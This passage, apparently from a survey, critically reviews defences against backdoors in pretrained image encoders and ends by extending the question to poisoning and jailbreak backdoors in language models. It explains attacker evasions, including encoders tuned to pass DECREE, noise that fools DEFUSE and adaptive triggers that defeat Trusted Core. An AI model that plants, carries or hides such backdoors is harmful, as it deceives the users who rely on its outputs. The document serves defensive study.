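The median absolute deviation is the median distance of the sizes from their own median. The constant makes the index comparable to a number of standard deviations. Suppose a classifier has five classes, whose smallest triggers have sizes 30, 90, 100, 110 and 120. The median is 100 and the distances from it are 70, 10, 0, 10 and 20, so the median absolute deviation is 10. Multiplying this by the constant gives 14.8, so the smallest trigger has an index of 70/14.8, or about 4.7. Neural Cleanse treats an unusually small trigger with an index above 2 as a sign of a backdoor.

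Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* on three classifiers built on one backdoored encoder. The attacker's target was a picture of the digit one from SVHN, a benchmark of house numbers, so only the SVHN classifier had a class for the target. Jia and colleagues had run a similar test with a separate backdoor for each task, so every classifier included its attacker's target class. All the encoders were pretrained on CIFAR-10.

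| Later task | Index, Feng and colleagues (target only in SVHN) | Index, Jia and colleagues (target in every task) |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, house numbers | 2.18 | 1.34 |
| STL-10, everyday objects | 1.23 | 1.25 |
| GTSRB, traffic signs | 1.49 | 1.94 |

Feng and colleagues conclude that scanning requires knowledge of the attacker's target and the matching task. ABS, another scanner, showed the same pattern. Its score was above its alarm level on SVHN but far below it on the other two tasks.

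This explanation seems incomplete. Such an encoder gives triggered images almost identical embeddings, so any classifier built on it would probably give most of them the same label, even if that label isn't "one". A small trigger should therefore exist for some class in each task. Feng and colleagues don't report which labels the triggered images received on STL-10 and GTSRB.

A backdoored classifier that includes the target class can still pass the scan, as all three of Jia and colleagues' classifiers did. On SVHN, both groups attacked the same digit but got scores of 1.34 and 2.18, on opposite sides of the alarm level. Neural Cleanse did better in a timing test by Feng and colleagues, where it missed only one backdoored model. A scanner whose results vary this much between experiments is a poor basis for trusting a download. It also can't be used when a customer classifies images by comparing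 them with text, because there is no trained classifier to scan.

MNTD trains many clean and backdoored models, then trains another classifier to tell them apart. Jia and colleagues tested it using 200 models of each kind. Its accuracy was 50% on 20 finished classifiers, no better than guessing, and an adapted version averaged 52% on six encoders. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that training more models might help, since the original MNTD work used up to 2,048 of each kind. However, Feng and colleagues cite 48 hours for creating one backdoored encoder by contrastive learning. At that rate, a single machine would need about 11 years to create 2,048 backdoored encoders.

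### DECREE: searching for a trigger without classes

Feng and colleagues designed DECREE to scan the encoder directly. The defender needs the encoder's weights and some sample images, but does not need labels, a downstream task or knowledge of the attacker's target.

Neural Cleanse needs a list of classes to test when it searches for a trigger. An encoder has no such list, so DECREE searches for a trigger that gives unrelated images nearly the same embedding. Feng and colleagues measured this effect on 1,024 random CIFAR-10 images. The table gives the average cosine similarity between the images' embeddings. Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction.

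| | Without trigger | With trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Clean encoder | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Backdoored encoder | 0.24 | 0.99 |

Adding a white square to a picture of a truck and a picture of a frog makes their representations almost identical in the backdoored encoder, but only slightly more alike in the clean one.

The real defender doesn't know about the white square and has to find something that works like it:

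1. Start with a random pattern t and a mask m. For each pixel, the mask has a value between 0 (keep the original) and 1 (replace it with the pattern).
2. Apply both to a batch of sample images, so that each image x becomes x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · t.
3. Compute the embeddings g(x′) and their average pairwise cosine similarity.
4. Adjust m and t to make the mask smaller while keeping that similarity above 0.99.
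5. Divide the size of the final mask by the largest possible size, and flag the encoder if the result is below 0.1.

In symbols, the search solves

minimise ‖m‖₁, subject to average cos(g(x′ᵢ), g(x′ⱼ)) > 0.99

where ‖m‖₁ is the sum of the mask's values. The paper first defines the mask the other way round, as the share of each pixel that stays, but minimising it only makes sense with the definition used here.

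For an image of 32 by 32 pixels, the cut-off of 0.1 is equivalent to completely replacing about 102 of the 1,024 pixels. The white square in the experiments covered 9.8% of the image, but the trigger DECREE recovered had a relative size of only 3.7%. Feng and colleagues explain that the encoder learns to respond to just part of the trigger. Even when the square covered 19.1% of the image, the recovered trigger stayed below 5%.

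The sample images don't have to come from the pretraining data. DECREE still separated clean from backdoored encoders when Feng and colleagues pretrained on CIFAR-10 and searched for triggers with STL-10 images. They normally used 1,000 images, but 50 gave almost the same trigger size. The road authority could therefore use a few dozen of its own photographs.

The search needs gradients through the whole encoder, which could be a problem for a user who can only train a head. But it changes only the mask and the pattern, and it took 15 to 20 seconds on two small image encoders. Neural Cleanse and ABS took roughly 3 to 10 minutes, plus more than an hour to train the classifier they scan.

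### 444 encoders, mostly with strong backdoors

Feng and colleagues tested DECREE on 333 backdoored and 111 clean encoders, including versions of CLIP's image encoder, using the same cut-off for all of them. DECREE detected 330 of the backdoored encoders and wrongly flagged two clean ones. The three it missed were all CLIP encoders whose attack target was a text caption. Feng and colleagues suggest that one target word appears in many different captions, so the triggered images are less tightly grouped.

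However, the collection favoured DECREE. For attacks with an image as the target, the collection included only encoders whose backdoor worked at least 99% of the time on the attacker's chosen task. DECREE also assumes the trigger is fixed and universal, meaning the same pattern works on images of every other class.

It missed both of the attacks on unlabelled data described earlier. The encoders with the coloured-square and CTRL backdoors each gave a recovered trigger of about 0.23, more than twice the cut-off. The coloured square succeeded less than 10% of the time in this test, so missing it did little harm. Missing CTRL is more serious because that attack can work well, and its trigger is spread over the whole picture, so there is no small patch to recover.

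An attacker can also design an encoder to pass the test, at some cost. Feng and colleagues built encoders that made triggered images less alike, and compared the recovered trigger size with the attack success rate:

| Strength of the evasion | Relative trigger size | Attack success rate | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.056 | 99.7% | Yes |
| Low | 0.084 | 93.6% | Yes |
| Medium | 0.140 | 69.9% | No |
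| High | 0.276 | 31.0% | No |

Feng and colleagues see the lower success rate as evidence that DECREE is hard to evade. This isn't very reassuring for traffic signs, because an attacker who can make a classifier misread seven stop signs in ten would probably accept the lower rate.

A positive result doesn't prove sabotage either. *Assimilation Matters* (2025), a paper on checking text encoders, reports backdoor-like behaviour in OpenAI's official CLIP that nobody had deliberately planted. A customer can still reject a flagged encoder and download another, but shouldn't accuse its publisher based on a positive result alone.

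### Checking each image as it arrives

If the authority has to use an encoder it can't confirm is free of backdoors, it can look for triggers in the images from its cars. *DEFUSE* does this by checking whether an embedding still describes the image it came from. The defender needs only the encoder's outputs and doesn't have to know how the attacker planted the backdoor.

The preparation relies on a diffusion model, which generates pictures by gradually removing noise. The defender takes a public one (the experiments mostly use Stable Diffusion XL) and fine-tunes it to generate pictures from the suspect encoder's embeddings. To check an image x, the defender then computes its embedding g(x) and generates a new picture x̂ from that embedding. A separate reference encoder φ, normally DINOv2, compares the two:

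s(x) = cos(φ(x), φ(x̂))

A low score means the pictures show different things, so the defender flags the image. The default cut-off is 0.1. For a clean photograph of a stop sign, the diffusion model should draw something like a stop sign. If a sticker moves the embedding to "speed limit", the model should draw a speed-limit sign, which doesn't match the photograph.

The comparison uses embeddings because an encoder discards much of a picture's detail. Two photographs of the same sign from different angles can have very different pixels. DeDe, an older method, also reconstructs images but compares their pixels, and it did badly in the *DEFUSE* tests at 224 by 224 resolution.

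Those tests covered seven attacks on two encoders (a small image network and CLIP). The main measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 when a method ranks every triggered image as more suspicious than every clean one. A random ranking would score about 0.5 if half the images had a trigger. *DEFUSE* scored between 0.81 and 0.96, while DeDe scored between 0.46 and 0.73. DECREE scored as low as 0.47, but this comparison is unfair because DECREE judges encoders rather than images.

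On the BadEncoder attack, *DEFUSE* found 93.4% of the triggered images, and 84.3% of the images it flagged had a trigger. If the test had equal numbers of clean and triggered images, as the scores of the weakest methods suggest, *DEFUSE* also flagged about 17% of the clean ones. That would be a serious problem on the road. If 100 of 100,000 photographs had a trigger, the authority would get about 93 correct alarms and more than 17,000 false ones. Reducing false alarms means missing more triggers. In a harder test, where 1% of the images had a trigger and each method could flag at most 10% of the data, *DEFUSE* found 39.4% of the BadEncoder images and 43.8% of those with the coloured square.

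A second stage largely fixed this. Like PatchSearch, it trained a classifier to recognise the trigger, using 10,000 clean images, and the classifier then found at least 99.8% of the triggered images in both cases. The authority could try the same on stored camera images, but only after some triggered images had reached its cars.

*DEFUSE* had mixed results outside everyday photographs. Without further training of the diffusion model, it wrongly flagged 17% of clean chest X-rays and 2% of clean images in one of two aerial datasets. The attackers' targets in the main tests were a banana and a lorikeet (a kind of parrot), which look very different from most other things in the test set. Attacks on traffic signs could be harder to detect, because a stop sign and a speed-limit sign are both signs on poles and the reference encoder may represent them too similarly.

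An attacker who knew the whole defence could add noise to the triggered images to make their reconstructions look more consistent. The chance that *DEFUSE* ranks a random triggered image as more suspicious than a random clean one then fell to 78%. Adding more noise as a counter-measure raised it back to 90%.

*DEFUSE* doesn't need a perfectly clean set of images for its preparation. Adding up to 30,000 poisoned images, about 3.3% of the total, had little effect. But the defender needs to trust the diffusion model and the reference encoder, which are also downloaded pretrained models. If the reference encoder responded to the same trigger, it could make a bad reconstruction look consistent.

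### Covering the image piece by piece

*BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) checks incoming images using only the suspect encoder. It divides each image into 256 squares, covers them one at a time in random order, and computes a new embedding after each step. It uses only the first three quarters of this sequence because the embeddings of clean images also change sharply once most of the image is covered.

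As more of the picture is covered, the embedding of a clean stop sign changes gradually, while that of a stop sign with a trigger sticker hardly changes at first, because the trigger largely determines it. Once enough of the sticker is covered, the backdoor stops working and the embedding jumps to one that describes the rest of the picture.

BackdoorIDS measures the average distance between the first five embeddings and multiplies it by a chosen factor. It uses the result as the radius for DBSCAN, the clustering algorithm that Telltale also uses. BackdoorIDS passes the image if the whole sequence forms one cluster and flags it if the sequence splits into two or more.

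Huang and colleagues report better detection than existing defences across several attacks and kinds of encoder. The method needs no sample images, extra models or training, but its results depend on the multiplying factor. A smaller factor finds more triggers but raises more false alarms. Clean images start with smaller distances in large pretrained models, so one setting may not suit every encoder. The jump depends on the trigger dominating the embedding, so a weaker backdoor that shifts the embedding only part of the way might not produce one.

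Each photograph needs about 190 passes through the encoder. That may be acceptable for a web service that checks occasional uploads, but it would be hard to manage in a moving car. *DEFUSE* also takes a lot of computation, since it runs a diffusion model for about 20 steps on every image.

### Comparing models from two providers

*Lie Detector* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) considers a customer who pays two independent companies to train a model for the same task. The companies follow the agreed procedure but may secretly add a backdoor. If only one company does, the trigger should affect the two models differently.

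The customer first searches for a small mask and pattern that push a model's outputs towards one target and make the two models disagree internally. To measure disagreement, Wang and colleagues use centred kernel alignment, or CKA. For each model, they take the activations of one layer on n images and build an n-by-n table K of how similar each image is to every other, after subtracting the averages. They then compare the tables:

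CKA = tr(K₁K₂) / (‖K₁‖ ‖K₂‖)

Here tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of K's squared entries. CKA is 1 when both models arrange the images in the same way, even if their embeddings have different lengths or scales. A backdoored model tends to put triggered images close together, whereas a clean one keeps different objects apart. In the deepest layer tested in a ResNet-18, CKA was 0.87 for clean models and 0.43 for backdoored ones.

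Clean models also have weaknesses that an optimiser can exploit, so a suspicious pattern doesn't always come from a backdoor. The customer therefore fine-tunes both models on 10% of the clean data and measures how often the recovered trigger works before and after. If the trigger's success rate on a model falls by more than 20 percentage points, Lie Detector classifies that model as backdoored, because clean fine-tuning should weaken a planted backdoor more than an accidental weakness. In six tests, this step reduced false alarm rates from between 10% and 30% to zero without changing the detection rates.

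Wang and colleagues tested 20 clean and 20 backdoored ResNet-18 models for each attack. On two image datasets with three attacks each, the detection rate was 100% in five cases, with no false alarms. In the sixth, it was 97.5%, with a false alarm rate of 5%. A single run on 20 models can't produce a rate of 97.5%, so the figures may be averages over several runs. Tests on CLIP used ten clean and ten backdoored models per attack, and detection rates were between 90% and 100%.

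In these tests, DECREE did much worse on CLIP than in its original evaluation, detecting between 45% and 87% of the backdoors and flagging 10% to 30% of the clean models. It did worst on BadCLIP, an attack designed specifically for CLIP, but it also missed more than a quarter of the simple patch backdoors on ImageNet.

Lie Detector's fine-tuning rule can fail if a backdoor survives fine-tuning. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, full fine-tuning lowered CTRL's success rate by less than 15 percentage points. A model whose recovered trigger behaved the same way would pass. Fine-tuning can also activate a backdoor. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates one that is dormant at download and appears after clean fine-tuning. Six of the seven defences tested, including Neural Cleanse and DECREE, did not reliably stop it.

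The comparison also depends on the two providers' models not sharing a backdoor. If both were trained on the same poisoned pictures, the trigger might affect them in much the same way. The main results don't show this case separately.

Lie Detector is a poor fit for a road authority that downloads an encoder. In its setting, the customer specifies the architecture and supplies the clean training data, although the paper's threat model also assumes that the customer has no access to the training data. Two public encoders may differ because their developers used different pictures or training methods, and the tests don't show whether Lie Detector can distinguish such differences from a backdoor.

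### What each method needs

An authority with the encoder's weights could run DECREE first, because it is quick and needs only a few photographs. If the encoder passed, a strong patch backdoor would be less likely, but a faint trigger or a dormant backdoor would still be possible. An authority that can only send images to an encoder and receive embeddings would have to check inputs instead.

| Method | What it judges | Access to the model | Sample images | Other models | Knowledge of the later task |
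|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | A finished classifier | Weights | Clean images for the task | None | Yes, and the task may need to include the attacker's target |
| DECREE | An encoder | Weights | 50 to 1,000, without labels | None | No |
| *DEFUSE* | Each incoming image | Queries that return embeddings | A large public set, mostly clean | A diffusion model and a trusted reference encoder | No |
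| BackdoorIDS | Each incoming image | Queries that return embeddings | None | None | No |
| Lie Detector | Two models for the same task | Weights and internal activations | About 1,000 clean images, plus 10% of the clean data for fine-tuning | A second model from an independent provider | Yes |

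## What can a user do when both the pretrained model and the fine-tuning data may be poisoned?

ASSET's tests on fine-tuning data started from a clean encoder, and BadEncoder's tests used clean fine-tuning data. A road authority that downloads an encoder and also buys its labelled photographs can't count on either being clean. Zhang and colleagues describe four situations it might be in:

| Situation | Where the backdoor is | Trigger | How it could happen |
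|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder poisoning | The encoder | One | Somebody uploads a backdoored encoder to a public site |
| Dataset poisoning | The fine-tuning data | One | A data supplier alters some photographs |
| Adaptive poisoning | Both | The same one in both | One dishonest company supplies both |
| Two independent attackers | Both | Two different ones | Neither attacker knows about the other |

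The authority doesn't know which of these applies, if any. It has no pretraining data, no clean reference set and too little memory to train the whole network. The attackers don't know how the authority will train or defend its classifier.

### Why cleaning one source isn't enough

Suppose the encoder maps any sign with a yellow sticker to the embedding of a speed-limit sign, and the fine-tuning set contains stop signs with the same sticker, labelled "speed limit". If the authority deletes every photograph with a sticker, the classifier still inherits the backdoor from the encoder. If it instead replaces the encoder with a clean one, the head learns the backdoor from the mislabelled photographs.

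A shared trigger can also turn a weak backdoor into a strong one. On ImageNet-10, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the coloured-square attack succeeded 36% of the time when only the encoder was poisoned and at least 87% of the time when the fine-tuning data contained the same square. For CorruptEncoder, which also poisons the pretraining images, the success rate rose from 58% to at least 92%.

Two independent attackers don't get in each other's way much either. In one test, a CorruptEncoder trigger worked on 34.9% of images and a BadNets trigger in the fine-tuning data on 82.7%, in the same classifier. (The paper says that the encoder attack was consistently the stronger one, which these figures contradict.)

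Even finding most of the poisoned images may not help. Zhang and colleagues put the same BadEncoder trigger in the encoder and in GTSRB traffic-sign data, then tried anti-backdoor learning, which makes the model unlearn the images with the lowest early losses. When the model unlearned 1,960 images, including 401 of the 525 poisoned ones, the attack still succeeded 98.0% of the time. Unlearning 5,881 images, including 520 poisoned ones, stopped the attack but reduced clean accuracy from 78.1% to 17.5%.

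### Removing the backdoor from the model

Removal methods change the finished model, so in principle they work wherever the backdoor came from. But most of them need clean data, either to fine-tune the model or to reconstruct the trigger, and this user has no data they can trust to be clean.

Even clean data wouldn't be enough if the user can only change the head. Zhang and colleagues tested two removal methods with some of the clean GTSRB images. FT-SAM, which fine-tunes on clean images, used 10% of them and cut the success rate of a BadNets attack from 95.0% to 20.6%, but accuracy fell from 81.8% to 21.9%. I-BAU, which searches for triggers and trains the model to ignore them, used 30% of the images and ended with 16.6% accuracy and a 21.2% attack success rate.

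Distilling a new encoder from the suspect one takes far more computing power than this user has. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number images, one backdoor still worked more than half the time after distillation.

Channel-wise Lipschitz pruning, or CLP, needs no data at all. A channel is one of the many feature detectors in a layer of the network, and a channel that carries the backdoor should react strongly when the trigger appears. If Fₖ(x) is the output of channel k for image x, and T(x) is the same image with the trigger, that reaction is

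‖Fₖ(x) − Fₖ(T(x))‖

The defender doesn't know the trigger and can't compute this. CLP therefore uses the channel's weights to compute σₖ, an upper bound on how much its output can change for a given change in its input (a Lipschitz bound). It prunes every channel in a layer for which

σₖ > μ + u·s

where μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the bounds in that layer, and the defender chooses u. With a mean of 1, a standard deviation of 0.2 and u = 3, CLP would remove channels with a bound above 1.6.

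Zhang and colleagues gave CLP an advantage in this test by specifying which part of the model was poisoned and trying values of u from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.1. No value gave both a low attack success rate and high accuracy. As u got smaller, attack success rate and accuracy fell almost together.

To find out why, they compared the bounds with the channels' actual reactions to the trigger. The two were positively correlated in a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on BadNets data, but not clearly so in an encoder poisoned with DRUPE, a relative of BadEncoder designed to keep the embeddings of triggered images looking natural. A large bound means only that a channel could react strongly, and the DRUPE backdoor seems to use channels with unremarkable bounds. The comparison covers only the last four convolutional layers of one poisoned encoder, so it explains that failure better than the others. In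 the dataset-poisoning test, CLP also had to prune the linear layers of the head, although its inventors had applied it only to convolutional layers.

### Trusted Core: starting from the clean data

Detection, suppression and removal all depend on a guess about what poison looks like. Zhang and colleagues propose looking for clean data instead and building the classifier up from there. Their method, Trusted Core, begins by training a head on all the suspect photographs with the encoder frozen. It records how each photograph is represented in three places, namely the encoder's output and the first two layers of the head. Then, for each class, it does the following:

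1. Cluster the photographs in each of the three layers with DBSCAN, and keep only those that belong to the largest cluster every time.
2. Find the 50 nearest neighbours of each remaining photograph in each layer.
3. Count the neighbours that have the same label and appear in all three lists.
4. Keep the photographs with the highest counts, up to 1% of the class. These are the seeds.

A typical speed-limit sign should keep the same speed-limit signs as neighbours from layer to layer. If the encoder is clean, a stop sign with a sticker may be near other stop signs in the encoder's output but move towards the speed-limit signs in the head, so its neighbours change. If the encoder contains the same backdoor, the stickered signs are probably already close together in its output, and only the rule about the largest cluster excludes them.

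The seeds are too few to train on, so Trusted Core expands them with confusion training. The seeds serve as the clean images, and the head learns from a weighted loss:

λ · L(suspect images, given labels) + (1 − λ) · L(seeds, random labels)

With a frozen encoder, the images with the lowest losses include both poisoned and clean ones, but those with the highest losses are almost all clean. The random labels have broken the link between the clean images' features and their labels, and these images have no trigger to compensate. Trusted Core adds the 5% of images with the highest losses to the seeds, then repeats the process with a new head. In the method description, the process stops when the subset reaches 10% of the data, but the experiments use 20% by default.

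Trusted Core next looks for trustworthy channels in the encoder. It first damages the model deliberately, changing only the normalisation parameters (which rescale each layer's features) until accuracy on the fine-tuning data falls below 20%. It then tries to repair the damage using the clean subset, adjusting only a multiplier for each channel, which starts at 1 and must stay between 0 and 1. Channels that help to recognise clean photographs should keep high multipliers. Trusted Core treats the 10% of channels with the lowest multipliers in each layer as untrusted and replaces their weights in the original encoder with random ones.

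Finally, it trains the head and the replaced channels on the clean subset while adding more data:

1. For ten rounds, add the images with the lowest losses from each class.
2. For another ten rounds, add the images with the lowest losses from the whole remaining dataset, whatever their class.
3. Train a temporary copy of the model on the images still left out, and add those whose loss falls least. Repeat until the model is training on 90% of the data.

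Here, unlike after confusion training, a low loss suggests that an image is clean, because this model has learned from clean images and has not learned to label a stickered stop sign as a speed-limit sign. The third step is for difficult clean images, such as a sign half hidden by a branch. The temporary copy should learn a trigger quickly and a half-hidden sign slowly, so a small fall in loss suggests that the image is clean.

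### How well it worked

The tests covered five encoder attacks, seven dataset attacks and five image datasets. Tests of seed selection alone covered 225 cases, with 10% to 30% of the target class poisoned, and every seed was clean in 212 of them. Random selection would do much worse. When 20% of the target class in CIFAR-10 is poisoned, Trusted Core takes 62 seeds from that class, and the chance of picking 62 clean images at random is about one in a million.

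Mistakes were more common on SVHN, where stray digits at the edges of the images leave fewer typical examples. In one SVHN test, six poisoned images got into the seeds.

The expanded subset was also fairly clean at 20% of the data, with at most seven poisoned images in 2,012. At 50%, the paper's table shows 82 of the 125 BadNets images in a subset of 2,500 for STL-10, which has only 5,000 labelled training images. That is 3.3% contamination, although the paper claims less than 1% at 50%.

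Zhang and colleagues report that the complete method kept attack success below 10% for encoder poisoning, dataset poisoning and a shared trigger. In their detailed results, attack success stayed below 7% in all 34 tests where the encoder was poisoned and the data was either clean or contained the same trigger. With two independent attackers, however, a BadNets trigger still worked 10.9% of the time on STL-10 after the defence.

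Some of these attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time even without Trusted Core. CTRL's success rate was 6.5% on GTSRB, and WaNet's was 3.3% on ImageNet-10. The seven dataset attacks don't include Narcissus, the clean-label attack that got past most of the older detectors.

The effect on accuracy varies much more. The table shows results, in per cent, from some of the tests with a poisoned encoder and clean fine-tuning data. The last column is the accuracy when Trusted Core is given clean data instead of having to select it, so it only filters the encoder and then trains the head and the replaced channels.

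| Encoder attack and later task | Attack success, before and after | Accuracy without defence | Accuracy with Trusted Core | Accuracy with encoder filtering only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder, STL-10 | 98.5 → 4.3 | 76.6 | 55.2 | 76.3 |
| BadEncoder, GTSRB | 99.6 → 3.9 | 80.8 | 90.9 | 90.1 |
| BadEncoder, SVHN | 97.6 → 3.8 | 65.4 | 85.9 | 92.2 |
| CTRL, CIFAR-10 | 44.9 → 3.1 | 75.3 | 56.7 | 62.4 |
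| Coloured square, ImageNet-10 | 36.5 → 0.4 | 82.9 | 72.4 | 85.8 |

The paper says that Trusted Core improves accuracy in most cases. When only the encoder is poisoned, accuracy improves in nine of 17 tests, all on GTSRB or SVHN, and falls in the other eight. The improvements come largely from training more of the model. Without the defence, only the classifier's head is trained, while Trusted Core also trains a tenth of the encoder's channels on the new task. When only the head of the filtered BadEncoder model was trained, accuracy on GTSRB was 63.7%, compared with 80.8% without the defence.

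Zhang and colleagues attribute the losses to STL-10's small size, since training stops at 4,500 images. Leaving out 500 images can't fully explain a 21-point drop. Filtering the encoder caused almost no loss on STL-10, so the damage must come from selecting the data and adding it gradually. The problem also isn't confined to small datasets. CTRL's 18.7-point loss is on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, and most of that loss comes from filtering the encoder.

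A road authority might be happy with the GTSRB results, where a backdoored encoder became a safer and more accurate traffic-sign classifier. A user with a few thousand photographs of other subjects would have to weigh the risk of keeping the backdoor against losing at least a fifth of the classifier's correct predictions.

Trusted Core also worked on vision transformers. These have no convolutional channels, so Zhang and colleagues treated the rows of each linear layer as channels. In seven tests, attack success fell from 63–100% to below 6%, and accuracy dropped by one to four points. However, the undefended transformers were only 58–72% accurate, which is too low for practical use.

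### Does it fit on the user's hardware?

The whole procedure took 1,102 seconds (just over 18 minutes) on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 encoder. The text gives peak memory use as below 5 GB, but the table lists 5,312 MB for seed selection.

Memory is the harder constraint in this threat model. Trusted Core updates few parameters at a time, but the normalisation layers and replaced channels are spread through the encoder, so training still passes gradients back through nearly the whole network, which is close to what Zhang and colleagues say the user's hardware often can't do. They don't report the memory needed for ordinary full fine-tuning, which would show how much the method saves, and a ResNet-18 is small by current standards. A user whose hardware can train only the head could select the clean data but not repair the encoder.

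### Stopping late, and attackers who know the method

The decision to stop at 90% of the data matters a great deal. Zhang and colleagues varied it in a test with the Blended attack on CIFAR-10, where 1,250 images were poisoned:

| Share of data used | Poisoned images included | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 | 2.3% | 80.6% |
| 85% | 5 | 3.7% | 82.3% |
| 90% | 13 | 5.9% | 87.4% |
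| 95% | 88 | 79.4% | 86.6% |

Raising the share of the dataset used for training from 90% to 95% brought the backdoor back, though 95% was still safe against SIG, a clean-label attack that adds a wave pattern to images. The right stopping point therefore depends on the attack, which the user doesn't know. If more than 10% of the whole dataset is poisoned, any model that trains on 90% of it must train on some poison. The main tests poisoned far less than that, 2.5% of the whole dataset for CIFAR-10.

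Zhang and colleagues assumed that the informed attacker knows how Trusted Core picks its seeds and has both the encoder and the dataset. The attacker's trigger is a faint pattern designed to make images resemble the target class's likely seeds in several layers at once. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 for different limits on how far the pattern may change each pixel, on a scale of 0 to 255.

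| Largest change per pixel | Attack success, no defence | Attack success with Trusted Core | Poisoned seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 83.7% | 5.7% | 0 |
| 8 | 96.1% | 13.4% | 1 |
| 12 | 96.5% | 21.5% | 4 |
| 16 | 96.8% | 92.5% | 38 |

The defence is nearly useless against a change of 16, which is only about 6% of the scale, although the paper presents the results as resilience against moderate changes. The attacker is also plausible. A dishonest company that sells the authority both its encoder and its photographs would only need to know how the defence works, and could learn that from the published paper.

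### Is clean data really easier to find?

Looking for clean data first lets the defender be extremely selective. A filter for CIFAR-10 has to find nearly all of the 1,250 poisoned images, while Trusted Core can set aside 99% of the dataset and still have the clean samples it starts from.

Selecting data carefully helps only if the selection criterion is right. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *META-SIFT*, tested five automatic methods for choosing 1,000 clean images from CIFAR-10, and many of the results were worse than choosing at random. Against the Narcissus attack, a random choice from the target class would have been 90% clean, but one method, which picks the images closest to a reconstructed "typical" example of each class, chose only poisoned ones.

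Zeng and colleagues then proposed META-SIFT, which splits the data so that a model trained on one part makes large errors on the other. A model trained on clean images should predict other clean images well and poisoned ones badly. Zeng and colleagues report that META-SIFT's selections were 100% clean under a wide range of attacks. When Zhang and colleagues ran it with a frozen encoder and 30% of the target class poisoned by the Blended attack, 68 of the 71 images it chose from that class were poisoned. Trusted Core chose no poisoned images. This is good evidence for Trusted Core over META-SIFT in transfer learning. It is also a reason for caution about Trusted Core, because META-SIFT's perfect results did not hold up when another group tested it in another setting, and all the results for Trusted Core so far come from its inventors.

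A defence that starts from clean seeds must also separate out almost all the poisoned images eventually. By the time Trusted Core trains on 90% of CIFAR-10, it has set aside 5,000 images. In the Blended test, these included 1,237 of the 1,250 poisoned images and 3,763 clean ones, equivalent to a detection rate of 99.0% and a false alarm rate of 7.7% for a conventional detector. Trusted Core has a better starting point than older detectors, but it can still discard many clean images while removing the poison.

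A defender who trains from scratch may be able to stop much earlier. Zhao and Wressnegger (2026), in *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy*, use no clean reference data and keep only about 55% of CIFAR-10. They add up the entropy of the model's prediction for each image over 40 epochs and keep the images with the highest totals. Predictions for images with a trigger quickly become confident, so those images have low totals, and the high-entropy images are also the most useful for training. During selection, the method also trains the model to make less confident predictions on the high-entropy images, which widens the gap between them and the images with triggers.

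Across eight attacks, at most 0.54% of the selected images were poisoned and the average attack success rate was 1.8%. Accuracy was 94.4%, the same as without a defence. Stopping Trusted Core early lowers its accuracy. At 70% of the data, its accuracy in the Blended test was 77.1%, compared with 84.8% for the undefended model.

Zhao and Wressnegger also stopped choosing equal numbers of images from every class, because equal numbers make poisoned images from the target class more likely to get in. Trusted Core has the same weakness. In its tests, adding images faster from each class raised the attack success rate more than adding them faster from the whole dataset. But Trusted Core needs seeds from every class, so it can't skip the target class.

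This makes the largest-cluster rule the most fragile part of the method. The rule assumes that clean images outnumber poisoned ones within each class. If stickered stop signs outnumber the genuine speed-limit signs, the largest cluster may consist of stickered signs, and Trusted Core would then use poisoned images as its seeds and build on them.

The tests of seed selection poisoned at most 30% of the target class, and a test of the expansion step poisoned at most 40%, so clean images were always the majority. On GTSRB, most of the dataset attacks also targeted the 50 km/h sign, which is the most common, with 2,250 images. The rarest signs have 210 images each. An attacker could outnumber the clean images of one of these signs with 211 poisoned images, about half a per cent of the whole dataset, and Trusted Core would choose only four seeds from that class.

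## Do the same settings describe language models and image-text models?

Suppose the road authority also wants an assistant that answers drivers' questions about signs. It needs a language model, which reads text and writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The three settings for image classifiers fit this case only loosely.

A developer usually trains a language model in several stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, much of it from the web. For a document with tokens x₁, …, x_N, the loss is

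−Σᵢ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

A language model's pretraining text needs no human labels, because each next token serves as the label for the tokens before it. In post-training, the developer fine-tunes the model on example conversations so that it follows instructions and refuses harmful requests.

| Defender | What it holds | Closest image setting | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer that pretrains and post-trains its own model | All the training data, the weights and a lot of computing power | Self-supervised adaptation | The data are too large to inspect, and outsiders may supply the post-training examples |
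| A company that fine-tunes open weights (a model anyone can download) | The weights and its own fine-tuning data | Transfer learning | Somebody else did the pretraining and often the post-training too |
| A customer who can only send queries | The replies | None | The customer has no data and no weights |

The image scheme treats the fine-tuning data in self-supervised adaptation as clean, but a language-model developer can't assume this. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) note in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that fine-tuning data often come from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, though they add that nobody has studied this route very closely.

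The company that fine-tunes open weights is in much the same position as the user with a suspect encoder and suspect photographs. However, many downloadable models are fine-tuned copies of a well-known base model, so the company can sometimes download the base too and see which weights have changed.

The customer with query access most resembles the outside auditor of audio models, but gets free text from each query, whereas the auditor gets one label from a fixed list.

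### No classes to compare

Many of the image methods depend on that fixed list of classes. Spectral signatures compares examples with the same label, and Neural Cleanse runs one search per class, or 43 searches for German traffic signs. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, by contrast, has 10²⁵ possible replies of just five tokens.

BAIT, a scanner from 2025, searches for the attacker's target text instead of the trigger. According to *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026), it starts from each token in the vocabulary and follows continuations that stay unusually likely across many harmless prompts. This method suits a backdoor that always produces the same text. It seems less suited to a jailbreak backdoor, which makes the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse, because the reply differs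 for each request.

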